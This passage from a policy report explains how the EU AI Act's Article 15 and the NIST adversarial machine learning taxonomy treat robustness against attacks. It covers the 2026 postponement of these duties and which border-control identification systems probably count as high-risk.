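Reports are also easier to compare if they describe attacks in the same terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March, classifies attacks and defences and defines terms for them. Using NIST's terms would help a buyer check whether two reports tested the same kind of attacker, but the buyer would still need the attack budget and the scores.

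### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and resistant to attack. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity too.

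The Act's terms differ from those used in research. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. A planted document is harder to place in these categories because it changes neither the training data nor the user's query. It probably falls under the article's general requirement that systems resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities.

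Article 15 sets no minimum score, with or without an attack, and does not specify which attacks to test. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could declare excellent recall on clean data and still have little guidance on how much recall the system should keep under attack.

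The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the wording of Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. One stated reason for the changes is the late preparation of technical standards. The regulation also adds a second way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, which include those on adversarial examples. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions.

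Of the three deployments above, border control is the most likely to fall under Article 15. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists remote biometric identification, or recognising people by comparing features such as their faces with stored data. The Act's recital on migration and border control, on the same site, also covers systems for recognising or identifying people, "with the exception of verification of travel documents". A watch-list search would therefore probably count as high-risk, while a gate that only compares travellers with their passports might not.

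The rules generally apply to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include most border systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.
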